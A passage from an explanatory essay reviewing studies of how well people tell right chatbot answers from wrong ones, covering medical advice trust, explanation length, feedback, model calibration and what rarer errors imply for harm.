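Among the seven answers that came with a disclaimer, the share of participants who would seek a second opinion ranged from 50%, for an accurate answer about a rash, to 89%, for advice to ignore heartburn. The advice therefore probably mattered more than the disclaimer. The disclaimers also differed in wording, which makes their effect hard to isolate.

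Denecke and Gabarron judged the answers' accuracy themselves, without a clinician's review. Their 95% confidence interval for the trust gap is narrow, from 1.88 to 2.14, but the calculation ignores differences between scenarios. Only five answers were inaccurate, so the gap could be quite different for another set of errors.

### Why the two studies disagree

The findings most likely conflict because some errors were easier to notice than others. Most people know that a doctor should look at severe or persistent symptoms, so ordinary caution is enough for them to reject advice to ignore such symptoms. Few people know the starting dose of labetalol, so "500 mg" looks as normal to them as "100 mg". The variation among the five errors in Denecke and Gabarron's study supports this explanation, since three times as many people accepted the mistaken advice about the headache as the mistaken advice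 about heartburn.

Participants in the medical survey could also compare answers and go back to change their ratings. One answer about chest pain told the user to call emergency services, which gave participants a standard for judging the other two. Similarly, in Sharma and colleagues' headline experiment, people ranked false justifications lower only when they saw the alternatives side by side. Warren and colleagues' participants saw only one answer, so they had nothing to compare it with.

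People could also have learned during the survey that some answers were bad. Everyone saw the exchanges in the same order, and in the published list the inaccurate answer is always the second of the three about each problem. The last two inaccurate answers were the ones that the fewest people called accurate. This could be a sign of learning, but those two errors may also have been the most obvious.

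Differences between the participants probably matter less. Warren and colleagues recruited regular AI users, while 62 of Denecke and Gabarron's 115 participants had never asked a chatbot for medical advice. But those 62 did not trust the advice significantly less than the others did, and trust was not significantly linked to age or to confidence in understanding health information.

Differences in how generously people rate cannot explain the gap either. They blur comparisons between people, but the medical survey's estimate of 83% includes them, as do the estimates of 55% and 52%.

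An experiment could separate the effect of how visible an error is from the effect of having other answers to compare. It would show the labetalol answers one at a time to some people and three at a time to others, along with more obvious errors such as advice to ignore chest pain. Until someone runs it, Warren and colleagues' result is the better guide to the son's situation, because he has a single answer with a plausible-looking number and nothing to compare it with.

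### Overestimating a model's accuracy

Seeing many answers is not enough to make people good at telling right ones from wrong ones. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Mark Steyvers and colleagues showed 122 people 40 answers each, with the model's usual explanation, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was right. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, which are now old models.

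Participants' AUC was 0.59 to 0.60 for all three models. The models' confidence, which the researchers calculated from the probabilities the models assigned to possible answers, had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. These probabilities therefore contained information about correctness that the models' explanations did not convey, which made them, in Brunswik's terms, a fairly valid cue that users could not see.

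Participants judged answers by the length of the explanation instead. In a second experiment with 179 people, longer explanations made participants more confident in the answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and a statement of the model's confidence.

People also overestimated how often the models were right. Steyvers and colleagues had chosen questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, and the models answered only 50% to 63% of them correctly. Someone who expected the models' usual accuracy would have overestimated them on such a difficult set. The experiment shows that users didn't notice the difficulty, but the size of their error may not apply to everyday questions.

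Whether people considered themselves knowledgeable made no clear difference. For GPT-3.5, people who expected to answer more than half of the questions on a topic correctly had an AUC of 0.600 on that topic, compared with 0.579 for the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

People who suspect a mistake may not know the right answer. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also chose their own answers, and 82% of the time they picked the model's. When they picked a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Matching the wording of explanations to the model's confidence helped participants tell its right answers from its wrong ones, but did not make their own answers more accurate.

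People were also poor at telling correct answers from incorrect ones when Palod and colleagues showed them exam answers without explanations. They judged 53.8% of the answers correctly. Knowledge seemed to make a large difference. Participants who said they knew the solution immediately judged 80.0% correctly, compared with about 47% for those who needed more time or couldn't solve the problem. These percentages come from subsets of a group of only 25 people, so they are rough.

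### Answers from doctors and from AI

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested longer answers to real patients' questions. The researchers took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors reply to patients, and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians assessed the AI's answers, and the researchers classed 56% as high in accuracy and 44% as low.

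In one of their experiments, 96 people each rated ten answers without knowing who had written them. Trustworthiness averaged 4.26 out of 5 for the high-accuracy AI answers, 4.06 for the low-accuracy ones and 3.85 for the doctors' answers. The gap between the two kinds of AI answer is a *d* of about 0.21, so a high-accuracy answer would outscore a low-accuracy one about 56% of the time. That is close to Warren and colleagues' figure, despite the different questions and a much older model.

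Willingness to follow the advice differed even less, at 4.00 and 3.85. Participants were also not significantly more inclined to look further after low-accuracy answers, though doing so might have protected those who couldn't identify the bad advice.

Participants may have preferred the AI's answers to the doctors' because the AI's were clearer. They rated their understanding at 4.58 for the high-accuracy AI answers, 4.48 for the low-accuracy ones and 3.97 for the doctors' answers. The researchers reproduce one doctor's answer, about taping an athlete's fingers, which is rambling and full of typing errors.

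The physicians' verdicts are an imperfect standard. An answer could count as low in accuracy if most of the physicians marked it "maybe", so the low-accuracy group included doubtful answers as well as wrong ones. The physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers. Physicians who knew the source rated the AI's answers as significantly less accurate, but when Shekar and colleagues asked six others who didn't know it, they found no significant difference in accuracy between the AI's answers and the doctors'. Some answers may therefore have been better than their classification suggests, which would make participants look worse at telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones than they were.

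### What users learn from experience

Users might do better after seeing how often a chatbot is right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Cameron Jones and colleagues had people discuss five difficult questions on subjects such as physics and probability with an AI assistant. The assistant had argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the earlier conversations, depending on the group.

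When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they relied on the helpful assistant 67% of the time and on the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the helpful assistant persuaded them 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%, and the researchers treat the two as equally persuasive. People evidently didn't recognize from the unhelpful assistant's arguments that it was always wrong.

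People's reliance on a helpful assistant tended to start high rather than building gradually, and it fell only when they saw evidence of mistakes. Arguing for the truth gave the assistant an advantage only when participants were already very confident in their own answer, perhaps because they then had something to test its arguments against.

Feedback of this kind teaches people how much to trust an assistant, but it doesn't necessarily help them tell its right answers from its wrong ones. In Yazan and colleagues' fact-finding experiment, people who trusted chatbots more were more accurate when the chatbot was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because higher trust made them more likely to accept its answers either way.

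Access to a chatbot can also make people forget that they can choose not to answer. In the five experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people could get AI advice that was usually wrong. They almost stopped answering "I don't know" and gave more incorrect answers. Their confidence rose while their accuracy fell, so their calibration worsened. When nothing was at stake, they answered more questions than people without AI but got fewer right, so some must have given up correct answers for the AI's wrong ones.

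### How often chatbots are wrong now

How often current chatbots are wrong depends on the model and the question. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), models answered 79% of the test questions correctly. The eight models in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) answered between 27.2% and 63.5% of questions correctly on MMMU-Pro, a much harder test. Researchers choose test questions partly for their difficulty, so error rates for everyday questions are probably lower.

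Both papers also examine whether the models' stated confidence is a useful cue. In the first, average confidence was 88%, nine points above accuracy, and overconfidence grew as questions got harder. In the second, answers given with more confidence were generally more accurate. On the harder test, however, all eight models were overconfident on average, and the best calibrated, Claude Sonnet 5, was overconfident by 10.1 points.

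Confidence figures like these could still help a user because, like Tom's estimates, they can be too high overall and still be higher for the more reliable answers. But a newer or more accurate model doesn't necessarily state its confidence better. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated and that newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones.

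### What changes when errors are rare

Many experiments make half of the chatbot's answers wrong. Palod and colleagues defend this choice by pointing out that if an AI is nearly perfect, people who trust everything will seem to judge well. The choice is reasonable for measuring how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, but it exaggerates how often failing to do so causes harm.

Without explanations, their participants accepted 60.4% of right answers and 54.2% of wrong ones. If people kept to these rates with more reliable chatbots, the results for every 100 answers would be:

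| Wrong answers from the chatbot | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 27.1 | 19.8 | 47% |
| 21 | 11.4 | 31.3 | 19% |
| 2 | 1.1 | 38.8 | 1.8% |

The table shows how the balance between accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones changes as a chatbot improves, though in practice people would probably accept more answers from a chatbot they knew to be better. When half the answers are wrong, accepting wrong ones is the larger problem. When two in 100 are wrong, these users reject 0.9 wrong answers and 38.8 right ones. They tell right answers from wrong ones so poorly that about 98% of the answers they reject are correct.

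Whether that caution is worthwhile depends on the stakes. If two answers in 100 are wrong, rejecting answers at these rates is better than accepting them all only if acting on a wrong answer does more than about 42 times as much harm as acting on a right one does good. A bad recipe is far below that threshold, but the overdose in the earlier example, which does 99 times as much harm as the right dose does good, is above it. The son would do even better to check the dose, because he could avoid the harm and keep the benefit of a right answer.

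Rare errors can also cause a lot of harm when many people use a chatbot. If a million people asked one about a dose and 2% got a wrong answer, 20,000 people would be given a wrong dose. If 54.2% of them accepted it, that would be about 10,800 people.

Better chatbots change users' calibration even if the users don't change. Someone who thinks every answer is 90% likely to be right overestimates a chatbot that is right 79% of the time by 11 points, and underestimates one that is right 98% of the time by eight. But she is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, because she still gives every answer the same estimate.

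Rare errors are also harder to learn from. If errors are independent, a user who checks ten answers has about a 9% chance of finding no mistakes when 21% of answers are wrong, and about an 82% chance when 2% are. Most people who checked ten answers from the better chatbot would therefore find no mistakes, and couldn't tell it from one that never made any. To estimate an error rate that low, someone has to check hundreds of answers, as Barbonus and colleagues did for drug doses.
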